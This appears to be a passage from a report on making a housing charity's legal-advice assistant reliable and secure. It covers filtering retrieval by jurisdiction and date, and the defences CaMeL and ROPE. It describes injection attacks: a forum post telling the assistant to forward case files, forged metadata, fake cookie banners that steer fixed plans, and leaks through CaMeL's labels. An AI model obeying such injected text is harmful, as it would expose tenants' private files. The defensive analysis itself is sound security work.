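| Statute on discrimination by landlords | England, Wales, Scotland | Yes |
| Advice on keeping records of a dispute | All of the UK | Yes |

A filter that accepted only the single label "Scotland" would have removed the statute and the advice on records, although both could help her.

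Even a good filter doesn't show which of the remaining sources takes precedence. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's research tool wrongly described the Nebraska Supreme Court as having reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. A filter for Nebraska should keep both courts' decisions, so it wouldn't have prevented this error.

Another tool, Ask Practical Law AI, answered that people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit. The article it cited covered the right jurisdiction, but the tool used only the description of the federal ban and omitted that the Fifth Circuit had held the ban unconstitutional. The US Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit later in 2024.

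### What tests of legal tools have measured

Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three commercial research tools in spring 2024. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. One cause they looked for was "inapplicable authority", which covers overruled cases and sources from the wrong jurisdiction, statute or court. Multiplying the share of answers that were hallucinations by the share of hallucinations with this cause gives a rough figure for how often it affected all answers.

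| Tool | Answers with a hallucination | Hallucinations involving inapplicable authority | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 17% | 38% | about 6% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 33% | 23% | about 8% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 17% | 34% | about 6% |

The last column is an upper limit on the share of identified errors that a jurisdiction filter might have prevented. The true share is probably well below it, because the category is broad. In one example, a tool answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines with a case about tax court deadlines. Both are federal matters, so filtering by place would not have helped.

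Newer tools from the same two companies also performed poorly in *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in US states. Westlaw's tool answered 58 per cent correctly and Lexis+ AI 64 per cent, while answering yes every time would have scored 50 per cent. A research tool that some of the researchers had helped to develop scored 83 per cent. The researchers didn't count how often a tool used the wrong state's law. The errors they describe include confusing related legal concepts and misreading exceptions, which can happen even when a tool searches the right state's law. They also warn that the keyword filters used to narrow the search can exclude valid provisions.

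Retrieval can have very high error rates when documents are worded similarly. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, searched 362 documents for answers about particular non-disclosure agreements, and more than 95 per cent of the retrieved passages came from the wrong document. In one case, a question that named the company Evelozcity retrieved the heading of another company's agreement. Contracts are unusually alike, so the rate for statutes or housing guides could be much lower.

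Reuter and colleagues roughly halved the mismatch across four collections by adding a short summary of the whole document to each passage before embedding it. They also tried summaries designed with legal experts to highlight what distinguishes one agreement from another, such as being governed by California law, but these did no better overall than plain summaries. This is a good reason to store jurisdiction as a label that code can check, because adding a word to the text only changes the similarity score.

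In *CrossLex*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate jurisdiction errors by describing situations without naming a place, then asking models for the outcome in China, California and Germany. In one situation, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. The contract may depend on a guardian's ratification in China and a legal representative's consent in Germany, while the minor may be able to cancel it in California. The first column of results shows accuracy when a question named one jurisdiction. The other columns show how often models matched jurisdictions to the right outcomes without retrieval.

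| Model | One named jurisdiction | China matched | California matched | Germany matched | All three matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 47.6% | 46.6% | 50.7% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 91.8% | 95.3% | 95.5% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 45.3% | 42.4% | 45.3% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 42.4% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 27.6% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models have learned the rules but fail to match them to the right legal system. That fits Llama, which often matched California correctly and China wrongly, but it fits GPT-5.6 less well. If the columns cover the same questions, GPT-5.6 matched none of the three jurisdictions in at least 42 per cent of cases. A model that swapped two jurisdictions' rules would often still get the third right, so some of these failures may come from the answer format. The low scores of the newer GPT and Gemini models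 are also harder to explain because the researchers kept only questions on which three models, including earlier GPT and Gemini models, agreed.

In tests, identifying the jurisdiction first and then searching only that jurisdiction's law improved the choice of answer in some settings, but produced only limited gains in answers that were both correct and properly cited. A model given law from the right jurisdiction may therefore still use it incorrectly.

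### Choosing the jurisdiction

Filtering also depends on identifying which jurisdiction the user means. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that models infer this partly from the language of the question, and that the inference can be wrong even when the answer is fluent and plausible. A question in English could come from Leeds, Glasgow or Sydney, which are all in different jurisdictions.

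The charity can avoid guessing the jurisdiction by having ordinary code set the filter from the property's address in the case file, which is safer than letting the model write it. The tenant's current location is less reliable, because someone who has moved to Glasgow may be asking about the deposit on a flat in Carlisle.

A web search tool's location setting may not restrict results to a jurisdiction. Anthropic's user_location setting accepts an approximate city, region, country or time zone. Anthropic describes it only as localising search results, so developers should assume that foreign sources can still appear. The country field is also too broad for the charity, because England and Scotland share the two-letter code GB.

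An allowlist can exclude foreign websites, but it can't separate two countries' laws on the same site. For example, legislation.gov.uk publishes both English and Scottish legislation, so the charity would need to label those documents itself or check each one after retrieval.

### Wrong and missing labels

A small error rate in the labels can cause a large error rate for a small jurisdiction. Suppose the library has 9,000 English passages and 1,000 Scottish ones, and 2 per cent of each have the other country's label. Then 1,160 passages are labelled Scottish, and 180 of them, or about 16 per cent, are English.

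- Scottish passages labelled "Scotland": 1,000 × 0.98 = 980
- English passages labelled "Scotland": 9,000 × 0.02 = 180
- English share of the passages labelled "Scotland": 180 ÷ 1,160 = 15.5 per cent

For an English tenant, only about 0.2 per cent of the passages labelled "England" would be Scottish. The overall label accuracy of 98 per cent would not show the difference, so the charity should check a sample from each country.

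Labels can also be too broad when software splits a document into passages. If a guide to renting in the UK has a separate chapter for each country and the software copies the label "UK" onto every passage, the filter will let passages from the English chapter through to Scottish tenants. To prevent this, someone has to label each chapter with its own country.

Excluding passages that have no jurisdiction label may remove the only page that answers a question, but including them may let in another country's law. For legal advice, excluding them is usually safer, provided that the charity's staff receive a list of the excluded pages and can add the labels.

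### What the filter does to an injection

A jurisdiction filter removes an injection only when the text containing it is outside the selected set. If the renters' forum thread is labelled "England", the filter keeps it from a tenant in Scotland but not from one in England. The code never examines the thread's text, so it can't distinguish an instruction to forward a case file from honest advice.

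An attacker may also be able to choose a page's jurisdiction label. If the software copies the country from the page's metadata, or has a model infer it from the text, whoever writes the page can make it appear to apply in Scotland, or everywhere. Labels are safer when staff set them from information that the page's author doesn't control.

Filtering before the search can help an injection that has the right label. In the eviction example, only two Scottish passages reached the first ten results without a filter. If an attacker's passage ranked fifth among the Scottish ones, it would not reach the model without a filter, or with one applied after the search. Filtering before the search would remove the English passages ranked above it and bring it into the first ten. The charity therefore still needs to decide which sources may enter its library, whatever country they cover.

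## What does limiting retrieval by date prevent?

Limiting retrieval by date can keep out rules that no longer apply or don't apply yet. Without a date limit, a system that retrieves only the right country's law can still mislead a tenant, because the law changes. For example, private landlords in England could evict a tenant without giving a reason until 1 May 2026. Whether a date filter works depends on which date it checks and whether the page still contains the text it had on that date.

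### Four dates that a filter can check

A document can be dated by when it was first published, when it was last edited, or when it was added to the database that the assistant searches. A law can also be dated by when it takes effect. These dates can be months or years apart.

The housing charity Shelter published *How the Renters' Rights Act will become law* in May 2025 and updated it in November, so the page now covers events from October. A filter that accepts anything published before June 2025 would let through information about those events.

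The gap between publication and entry into force can be longer. The *Renters' Rights Act 2025* became law on 27 October 2025, but most of it came into force later. The table combines information from section 145 of the Act, *The Renters' Rights Act 2025 (Commencement) (Wales) Order 2026*, and the UK government's November 2025 roadmap, *Implementing the Renters' Rights Act 2025*.

| Part of the Act | Start date |
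|---|---|
| Ministers' powers to make regulations | 27 October 2025 |
| Councils' new powers to inspect homes and demand documents | 27 December 2025 |
| End of no-fault evictions by private landlords in England | 1 May 2026 |
| Some Welsh provisions on discrimination over children or benefits | 1 June 2026 |
| The same tenancy reforms in social housing | Planned for 2027 |
| Compulsory membership of a landlord ombudsman | Expected in 2028 |

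For 186 days, an assistant that preferred the newest law could have told private tenants that no-fault evictions had already ended. Filtering by publication date would not have prevented this, because the Act had been published. A single start date for the whole Act would not have worked either. Its provisions take effect at different times, so someone has to label each one with its own start date.

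The date label may also have to come from another document. Section 145 of the Renters' Rights Act 2025 doesn't mention 1 May 2026, because it leaves most start dates to ministers. They set this one in separate regulations, made a fortnight before that date, according to New Law Journal's *Civil way* (2026). The official publisher's listing, *Renters' Rights Act 2025 (Commencement No. 2 and Transitional and Saving Provisions)* (TSO, 2026), gives the regulations' publication date as 20 April.

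Even with the right start date for the Act, the answer for some tenants depends on when their tenancy began as well as on today's date. The Act gives landlords a new ground for eviction when they want to sell, but according to New Law Journal, that ground doesn't apply to certain tenancies that began before 1 May.

### Records with two timelines

In *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, a June 2026 survey, Hudson de Martim of Brazil's Federal Senate recommends storing legal dates in bitemporal records, which have two time ranges. Valid time is the period in which a rule has legal effect, and transaction time is the period in which the official record contains that version of the rule. The same method works for a charity's database.

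Suppose the charity's staff don't enter the end of no-fault evictions until 8 May 2026, a week late. The software closes the old entry rather than overwriting it, and adds two new ones.

| Can a private landlord in England evict without a reason? | In force from | In force until | In the database from | In the database until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Before 2026 | No end date | Before 2026 | 8 May 2026 |
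| Yes | Before 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 8 May 2026 | No end date |
| No | 1 May 2026 | No end date | 8 May 2026 | No end date |

A query then specifies two dates: *T*, the date on which the law matters, and *K*, the date whose state of knowledge the user wants. The software returns a record if both conditions hold:

- in force from ≤ *T* < in force until
- in the database from ≤ *K* < in the database until

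For an eviction notice dated 2 May, setting *K* to today returns the third row, which has the correct law. Setting *K* to 2 May returns the first row, which explains why the assistant gave a tenant the wrong answer that day. With only one date per rule, staff could correct the entry but couldn't trace how the mistake happened.

Point-in-time retrieval finds the version of a law that was in force on a given date. De Martim illustrates it by asking whether Brazil's constitution included a right to housing in 1999. It didn't, because an amendment added housing to the list of social rights in 2000. A similarity search can't reliably find the 1999 version, because successive versions share almost all their words and so have nearly the same embedding. Storing a full copy of the law after each amendment can make this worse, because the search may fill its results with identical copies of unchanged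 passages.

Filtering legal text by date can miss changes in how courts interpret it. The wording of Brazil's presumption of innocence has stayed the same since 1988, but courts reversed their position in 2009, 2016 and 2019 on whether a prison sentence can start before the final appeal. A date filter would return the right words for all those years but miss the reversals. De Martim therefore wants databases to record binding decisions as events that change a rule. His argument is theoretical, and he doesn't test how much a bitemporal database improves answers.

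### Dated statutes in a legal search agent

Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, tested a simpler version on Chinese law. They collected every historical version of 16 major statutes and gave each article a start and end date. When their agent, LegalSearch-R1, looks up a statute, a model extracts the date from the query and ordinary code removes every article not in force at that time. The software then ranks the rest. The agent can also search the web.

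One task was to recite an article as it stood in a given year. Models without search did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, close to the end of their training data, and worse on older and newer ones. LegalSearch-R1 scored 96.7 out of 100 for overlap with the correct text, against 63.3 for the best model without search and 54.0 for the best agent that relied on web search.

Filtering by date led LegalSearch-R1 to the correct answer in an inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004. Under the law at the time, a recorded will could not override a notarised one, but China's 2021 Civil Code changed the order of priority. LegalSearch-R1 retrieved the old law, while the systems compared with it applied the current code and reached the opposite conclusion.

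Agents also have to detect that the date matters. On two test sets, each with more than 500 questions that mention a year, the other search agents wrote between 97 and 227 queries containing a date. LegalSearch-R1, which Fan and colleagues trained partly on dated questions, wrote 502 on one set and 537 on the other. The charity could avoid relying on the agent for this by having ordinary code take the date of the eviction notice from the case file.

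The researchers measured the statute library's value by removing all of it, so the results don't separate the benefit of using the date to choose the right version from the benefit of having exact legal text. Having the right text also didn't guarantee the right conclusion, as LegalSearch-R1 predicted only 13 per cent of prison terms correctly, no better than several rivals.

### What search engines let through

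The charity can control the dates in its own library, but on the open web it has to rely on a search engine's date filter. The best evidence on those filters comes from research on forecasting. To avoid waiting months for an outcome, researchers often test models on past questions and limit the search to pages published before each question opened. If later pages get through, the model can look up the answer.

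El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often this happens. They had a model write 10 to 20 searches for each of 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus with known outcomes from 2021 to 2025. They ran the searches on Google and DuckDuckGo, with the date filter set to the day the question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question from each search engine. DuckDuckGo returned usable results for 389 of the questions. Another model then judged 38,879 pages from Google and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo, scoring each page from 0 to 4 for how much its information from after the question opened revealed about the outcome.

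About a third of the pages from each search engine contained information from after the cut-off. The next table shows the share of questions with at least one page at each level or above.

| Most revealing page for the question | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Later information on the topic, or worse | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| A weak hint about the outcome, or worse | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| A major clue, or worse | 71.0% | 81.2% |
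| The answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

These rates are high partly because one leaking page in 100 is enough for a question to count. Among 93 questions for which Google had returned the answer, an average of 2.6 pages per question revealed it. An assistant that reads only the first five results would probably see fewer leaks, though that depends on how high the leaking pages rank.

Leaks were more common when the cut-off was older, because older pages have had more time to change. Between 46 and 48 per cent of pages contained later information for questions from 2021 and 2022, compared with about 27 per cent for questions from 2025.

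El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on forecasts, using the Brier score:

Brier score = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ(*f* − *o*)²

Here *f* is the forecast probability, *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and *N* is the number of questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. One model received different groups of pages for the same 93 questions.

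| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Pages without later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Weak hints, major clues and answers | 9.6 | 0.128 |
| Major clues and answers | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Answers only | 2.6 | 0.129 |

Without later information, the model did barely better than always answering 50 per cent. Giving it major clues and answers improved its score to about 0.11. That improvement exaggerates the effect of leaks on an ordinary test, because all 93 questions had a page with the answer, and the model received the leaking pages without the dozens of clean ones a search would also return.

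### How later text passes a date filter

El Lahib and colleagues identified four ways that later information gets past a date limit. The simplest is that a page is updated after it first appears. For example, a search limited to pages from before November 2021 returned a database of North Korean missile tests that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023.

A page's related content can leak later information even when the article itself hasn't changed. The same question brought up a 2016 article, and a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.

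Dates in a page's metadata can also be wrong. One page listed 2020 as its last update but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. A second safeguard, software that checks each page's stated date after the search, fails to catch pages like this.

Fourth, a page can reveal the answer by what it leaves out. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, a search limited to 2021 returned a CNN timeline of the conflict up to 2025. The timeline listed no war, so a model could infer the answer. The page's URL contains "2025/06", but the date filter still let it through.

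These examples are easy to check, but the overall rates depend on the model that judged the pages. On 134 pages that people had also scored, the model gave the same score 76 per cent of the time, with the two lowest levels counted as one. Most disagreements were by one level. The researchers had tested drafts of their instructions to the model on these same pages, so agreement on new pages could be lower.

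Counting questions instead of pages also magnifies any false alarms. If the judge wrongly reported a major clue on one page in 1,000, about 10 per cent of questions with 100 pages would have at least one false report. The judge may also have missed leaks, because it received only selected passages from long pages.

The improvement in forecasts doesn't fully confirm the judge's scores. The judge had access to each question's outcome, so it may have given high scores to pages that pointed towards the right answer, even if they contained nothing from after the cut-off. Such pages would also improve the forecasts. The same model made the forecasts, so it may also have misread some pages in the same way in both roles.

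### Checking the content as well as the date

*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) cuts off each search at the day before the outcome, and the model making the forecast can't change that date. A separate model then reads the title, address, date and excerpt of every result and removes any that contain information from after that date. This second model isn't given the question or the answer, so it can't favour results that support the right outcome.

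The researchers had another model check 10,000 of the remaining results for facts from after the cut-off. It flagged 137, or 1.37 per cent, and people confirmed all of them. They also checked 1,000 results that the model had passed and found no leaks. By the rule of three, up to about 0.3 per cent of the passed results could still contain leaks, which would bring the total to nearly 1.7 per cent.

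That is far below the third of pages in the other study, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Ma and colleagues examined short excerpts from a different search service and counted only facts about events that had happened. Their questions were all from 2026, so the pages had little time to change. They also didn't audit the results before the content check, so the 1.37 per cent doesn't show how many leaks the check removed.

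In a separate experiment, four models answered the same 300 questions from saved search results, with and without the check. With the date limit alone, they scored 12.65 to 16.35 points higher out of 100. That is more than the 11 points between the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main test, so a loose date limit could change a ranking completely.

Only part of that gap comes from leaks. The content check kept 40 to 43 per cent of the results, and some of what it removed was harmless, such as speculation and schedules for future events. Losing useful evidence would also have lowered the scores.

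The models still scored 10.65 to 18.56 points higher with the filtered results than without any search, whereas clean pages made almost no difference in the study by El Lahib and colleagues. Timing may explain this difference, because plenty of legitimate news may already point to an outcome the day before it happens, but there is much less when a question first opens.

### New text in old pages

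Neither forecasting study included a planted injection, so any conclusion about security is an inference. The gaps that let later facts through should also let injections through, so a date filter on live pages does not exclude an injection newly added to an old page.

On the renters' forum, for instance, someone could reply today to a thread from 2019, and a filter that checked only the date the thread was started would accept the new text. An attacker might not need to edit the old page if it displays recent comments or headlines from elsewhere on the site. Someone who controls a whole site can put any date in its pages' metadata.

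A content check like the one in OracleProto wouldn't close this gap, because it looks for facts from after the cut-off, and an instruction to forward a case file may not contain any.

A frozen copy gives a firmer guarantee. The charity stores a page on a known date, and the assistant reads only the stored version. Nothing an attacker later adds to the live page can reach the assistant, whatever date the page displays. Reading the copy also sends no request to the live site, which removes one possible route for leaking private data.

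The guarantee depends on how the charity makes and uses the copy. A saved page can still change if it loads comments or images from the live site. If the software opens the live page when a copy is missing, an attacker could use any page the charity hadn't stored. Staff can detect later changes to a file by recording its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents.

Freezing a page doesn't remove an injection that was already there. Khodayari and colleagues found that most of the year-old copies they checked already contained one. The charity still has to choose its sources and clean the copies.

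El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen copies of web pages for forecasting tests but didn't try them. They describe a system by the company FutureSearch that chooses pages from live Google results but returns stored versions of them. Today's ranking may still contain clues to the outcome of a past question. This matters less for security, because an attacker who manipulated the ranking could change which stored page the assistant read but not its contents.

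### Corrections and new law

A frozen copy also excludes corrections and new law. If the charity had copied its sources on 15 April 2026 and never updated them, the assistant could still tell a tenant in June that her landlord needed no reason to evict her. The library might include the government's November roadmap, which announced the change in the law, but not the regulations that put it into effect.

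Updating the library once a month might not have been enough. The regulations appeared on 20 April, 11 days before the reforms started. If the monthly update was equally likely to fall on any of 30 days, it had about a 37 per cent chance of falling within those 11, so the library would more likely than not have lacked the regulations when they took effect.

More frequent updates bring in both corrections and injections sooner. With an update every *n* days, corrections and newly planted instructions both take *n* ÷ 2 days on average to reach the assistant. Someone has to review the changes to separate the two. Software can compare each new copy with the previous one and show staff only the passages that differ.

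That is practical for a few official guides but not for a busy forum. The charity could update its copy of legislation every day, review changes to its main advice pages weekly, and leave the forum out. Even daily updates can miss changes to the law. The government's legislation website, legislation.gov.uk, warns that its revised texts may not be fully up to date.

A filter that accepts only recent pages could remove an old Act that still applies, or the earlier rules that a tenant needs for a dispute from March 2026. Legislation.gov.uk keeps earlier versions of many laws, though none from before February 1991, so the charity could store the old and new rules together and choose between them by the date of the dispute. Showing that date in the answer would let the tenant or a caseworker notice if the software had used the wrong date.

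## How do limits on access and action contain an injected instruction?

Suppose the instruction on the renters' forum gets past every filter and the charity's model follows it. The model can still only write requests, which an ordinary program carries out or refuses, so the damage depends on what that program permits.

### How many case files one injection can reach

Least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs for its current task. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* traces the principle to work by Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. Developers can easily ignore this principle when connecting an assistant to a database, because the quickest method is to create one account that can open everything and let the model decide what to fetch.

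An assistant with such an account is a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using authority they lack. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler that had permission to write in a system directory. A user without that permission named the billing file as the destination for some output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. At the charity, the forum poster has no right to open any case file, but the assistant does.

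Permission-aware retrieval takes away the extra authority. When a caseworker uses the assistant, the software takes her identity from her login, looks up which files she may open, and searches only those. Each passage in the search index needs a label recording who may read it, and the charity has to update the labels when a case changes hands.

In this invented example, the charity holds 40,000 case files. The caseworker is responsible for 60 of them and has one open when she asks about repainting. The injected instruction is a request for every file the assistant can find.

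| What the software lets the assistant open | Files within reach | Share of all files |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, through one shared account | 40,000 | 100% |
| Files the caseworker may open | 60 | 0.15% |
| The file she has open | 1 | 0.0025% |

These figures are for one session, but many sessions can retrieve the same forum thread. If 20 caseworkers with separate caseloads all retrieve it, the injection could reach 1,200 files if each session has its caseworker's permissions, or 20 if each session is limited to the open file.

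Permission-aware retrieval also gives little protection when the user has broad permissions. If the charity's director can read all 40,000 files, an injected instruction in her session can make the assistant retrieve any of them. Limiting every session to the open file solves this, but then the caseworker can't ask which of her other tenants have the same landlord. The charity could let her add files by selecting them on screen, as long as the assistant can't operate that control.

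### A rule in the prompt and a rule in code

The charity can limit the assistant's web searches to official sites by writing "search only official sites" in the system prompt, or by having a program check each requested address against an allowlist and refuse any that isn't on it. The model reads the prompt rule in the same sequence of tokens as the injected instruction, so the rule only makes a visit to an unofficial site less likely. No wording in the forum post can change which addresses the program allows.

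Security engineers call a program like this a reference monitor. The idea dates from a 1972 report by Anderson, which set three requirements: the monitor must check every access, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify. The first requirement is easy to overlook. If the assistant has two tools that can open web pages and the program checks only one of them, an injected instruction can make the assistant use the other.

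If the model fills in a search filter, the filter can look like a rule enforced in code without protecting anything. Suppose the case-file search takes a query and a caseworker's name, and the model supplies both. In normal use, the model enters the right name, the database applies the filter exactly, and the logs show a filter on every search. But an injected instruction can make the model enter a different name or leave the field blank, and the database will still run the search.

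To prevent this, the program can work out the permitted files, *P*, from the caseworker's login. If *F* is the set of files that match the model's filter, the program searches only the files in both:

files searched = *P* ∩ *F*

This set cannot contain a file outside *P*, so the model can narrow the search but not widen it. If the model leaves its filter blank, the program searches the caseworker's 60 files instead of all 40,000.

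### Removing one of the three ingredients

Data theft needs all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta" (private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally), so a designer can prevent it by removing any one. Meta's "Rule of Two", published in October 2025, turns this into a limit for each session. An agent should have no more than two of these: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. It can have all three only if a person supervises it or there is another reliable check. Meta's last condition is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as deleting a file.

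The charity could split its assistant into three versions.

| Version | What the charity removes | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Public helpline | Case files | Answers about their own tenancy |
| Casework assistant | Web pages and incoming mail | Advice from outside the charity's own library |
| Research assistant | Email and live web access | Automatic sending and the newest pages |

The research assistant would have to read saved pages, because even requesting a web address can leak private data. A system with only two ingredients can still do harm. If an injection took over the helpline, it could still send a tenant false or abusive advice.

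Splitting the work between sessions is less restrictive, but it's easy to get wrong. If one session searches the web and writes a summary, the summary may still contain the injected instruction when a later session reads it alongside the case file. The charity would have to pass on only values of a fixed type, such as a date or a choice from a menu, or treat the summary as untrusted too.

### Planning before reading

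Another approach lets one system handle both private data and untrusted text but keeps the untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. In the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, the privileged model plans the work, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. An ordinary program runs the plan and passes values between the steps.

In the strictest version, the privileged model writes the whole plan before the software retrieves anything, so an instruction in the forum post can't add a step that emails a case file.

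This works best when the planner can predict what it will need. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested it on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such agents normally look at the screen before each action, but these had to plan in advance for surprises such as cookie banners and failed clicks. The average plan had 213 lines of code and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 tool calls for the simulated tasks in AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the design kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of frontier models.

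Foerster and colleagues also found a way to attack a fixed plan, which they call branch steering. Almost every plan includes a branch for closing cookie banners, so an attacker can put a fake banner in an advertisement. The quarantined model classifies it as a cookie banner, the program follows the branch for closing it, and the click opens the attacker's site. The attacker adds no steps to the plan, but uses false information on the screen to control which of the planned steps run.

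### CaMeL and the origin of each value

Even if the plan is sound, an injection can change the information it uses. Suppose the caseworker asks the assistant to send a tenancy agreement to the deposit scheme, using the address in the scheme's letter. The privileged model writes four steps:

1. Find the letter.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the email address.
3. Open the tenancy agreement.
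4. Send the agreement to that address.

An injection in the letter can't add a fifth step, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address in step 2. The program would then carry out the plan correctly and send the agreement to the attacker.

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, addresses this by tracking where each value came from. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains, the privileged model writes its plan in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the plan and attaches two labels to every value, one for its sources and one for who may read it. Before each tool call, a short piece of code called a policy checks the values and their labels, then allows or refuses the call. In the example, the address is labelled as coming from the letter, so a policy that accepts recipients only from the caseworker's request or the charity's address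 book will refuse the call.

The same policy will refuse the deposit scheme's real address if it appears only in the letter. Whether CaMeL is practical depends on how often this happens, and published results differ enormously. Its designers reported no successful injections within their threat model on AgentDojo. According to *Adaptive Evaluation*, CaMeL solved 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system, and used nearly three times as many tokens.

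In later tests, other researchers found a much greater drawback. *AutoDojo* ran CaMeL with five models on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, used 90 simulated tasks in office work, software development and an online marketplace. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, used AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require an agent to change its plan midway.

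| Test | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success rate, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, CaMeL's designers | 84% | 77% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, *AutoDojo* | 63–90% | 26–53% | 0–1.8% |
| Office, software and marketplace tasks, Zhang and colleagues | 95.3% | 13.3% | 1.3% |
| AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, Ma and colleagues | 46.7% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in every test, but the last row shows little about security because a system that can't complete any tasks is unlikely to complete an attack either. *AutoDojo* notes that CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each AgentDyn setting, and did not test it there for that reason.

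Differences in policy explain part of the variation in CaMeL's results. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its task completion in AgentDojo's banking tasks. Some researchers test CaMeL with the checks off. *MetaPI* (2026), for example, used a default policy that allows every tool call, so all the protection came from the fixed plan. Two results for "CaMeL" may describe systems with very different protection. Results also depend on the model, since a weaker planner writes worse plans. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss in task completion will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

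### Gaps in the tracking

Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL's labels. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a step that depends on a secret changes it. If the secret causes the plan to skip that step, the variable stays unmarked, even though its unchanged value now reveals the secret. The policy will then allow a later step to send an email based on that variable.

A second leak comes from code outside the tracked part of the system. When a policy blocks a plan, this code lets the system try again, and whether a block occurred can reveal one yes-or-no fact about the private data. An attacker who can repeat this enough times can recover the whole secret.

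Garby and colleagues built a language in which every operation carries the labels along, and used a computer to check their proof that the tracking is sound. An agent written in it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The proof covers the tracking but not the choice of labels, so if the charity marks the forum as trusted, the system will treat the forum post as trusted text.

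Labels can also get lost when one agent passes work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes an injection that starts in a database and crosses between agents this way. If the second agent treats the first one's message as a user's request, it gives text from the database a user's authority.

CaMeL checks each tool call only when the plan reaches it, so a long task may fail at the last step. Its policies also can't easily express a rule about the whole plan. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a map of every path it could take and checks the map before any tool runs. For example, the charity could require a caseworker's approval before any step that sends a case file. If a path lacks that approval, the checker returns the path to the planner, which can add the missing step. The map simplifies loops, so the checker sometimes rejects a safe plan.

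### Choosing trusted sources for each task

ROPE, published in August 2026, focuses on the origin of values, as CaMeL does, but doesn't fix the plan in advance. The agent can read untrusted text and then change its plan. Code checks only the calls that change something or send data out, and only the sensitive parts of those calls, such as the recipient of a payment.

For each sensitive part, a model chooses a rule from a short list before the task starts. It reads the user's request and trusted account details but nothing the agent retrieves later. One rule accepts only values in the request. Others also accept values from a source the user named, such as an email from a verified sender, or from protected records such as the user's past orders. Ordinary code then checks that the proposed value appears in full in one of the accepted sources.

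ROPE allows delegated tasks that a defence may block if it plans from the user's request alone. In one test, the user asked the agent to download a document that Lily had shared by email and send her a summary. DRIFT, an earlier defence, had guessed Lily's address while planning, so it rejected her real address and sent the summary to the guessed one. ROPE accepted the real address because the user had named Lily and the email system had verified her as the sender.

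On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, agents using ROPE completed 36.7 per cent of tasks, and 0.3 per cent of static attacks succeeded. Without a defence, agents completed 46.7 per cent of tasks, and 49.6 per cent of static attacks succeeded. Agents completed 18.3 per cent of tasks with DRIFT and 6.7 per cent with Progent, which the next part describes.

*AutoDojo*, which has the same lead author, reports higher attack success rates for ROPE on the same benchmark and model: 2.1 per cent for static attacks and 2.9 per cent for adaptive ones. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, static attacks succeeded 15.2 per cent of the time. These rates are still much lower than an undefended agent's, but the 0.3 per cent looks like a favourable result, and ROPE needs testing by people who didn't design it.

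Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could write will never pass a rule based on its source. The proof assumes that the platform identifies senders correctly and that the developers have listed every sensitive part of every tool. The proof doesn't show that the agent uses an accepted value for the right purpose. If the charity's rule accepts any address in the caseworker's records, an injection can't send a file to the forum poster, but it might send one tenant's file to another tenant.

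### Adaptive attacks on defences in code

Most filters did well against static attacks but failed against adaptive ones, and defences in code may do the same. *Adaptive Evaluation*, published in June 2026 by researchers at the security company LaunchSafe, describes a way to test this and applies it to Progent.

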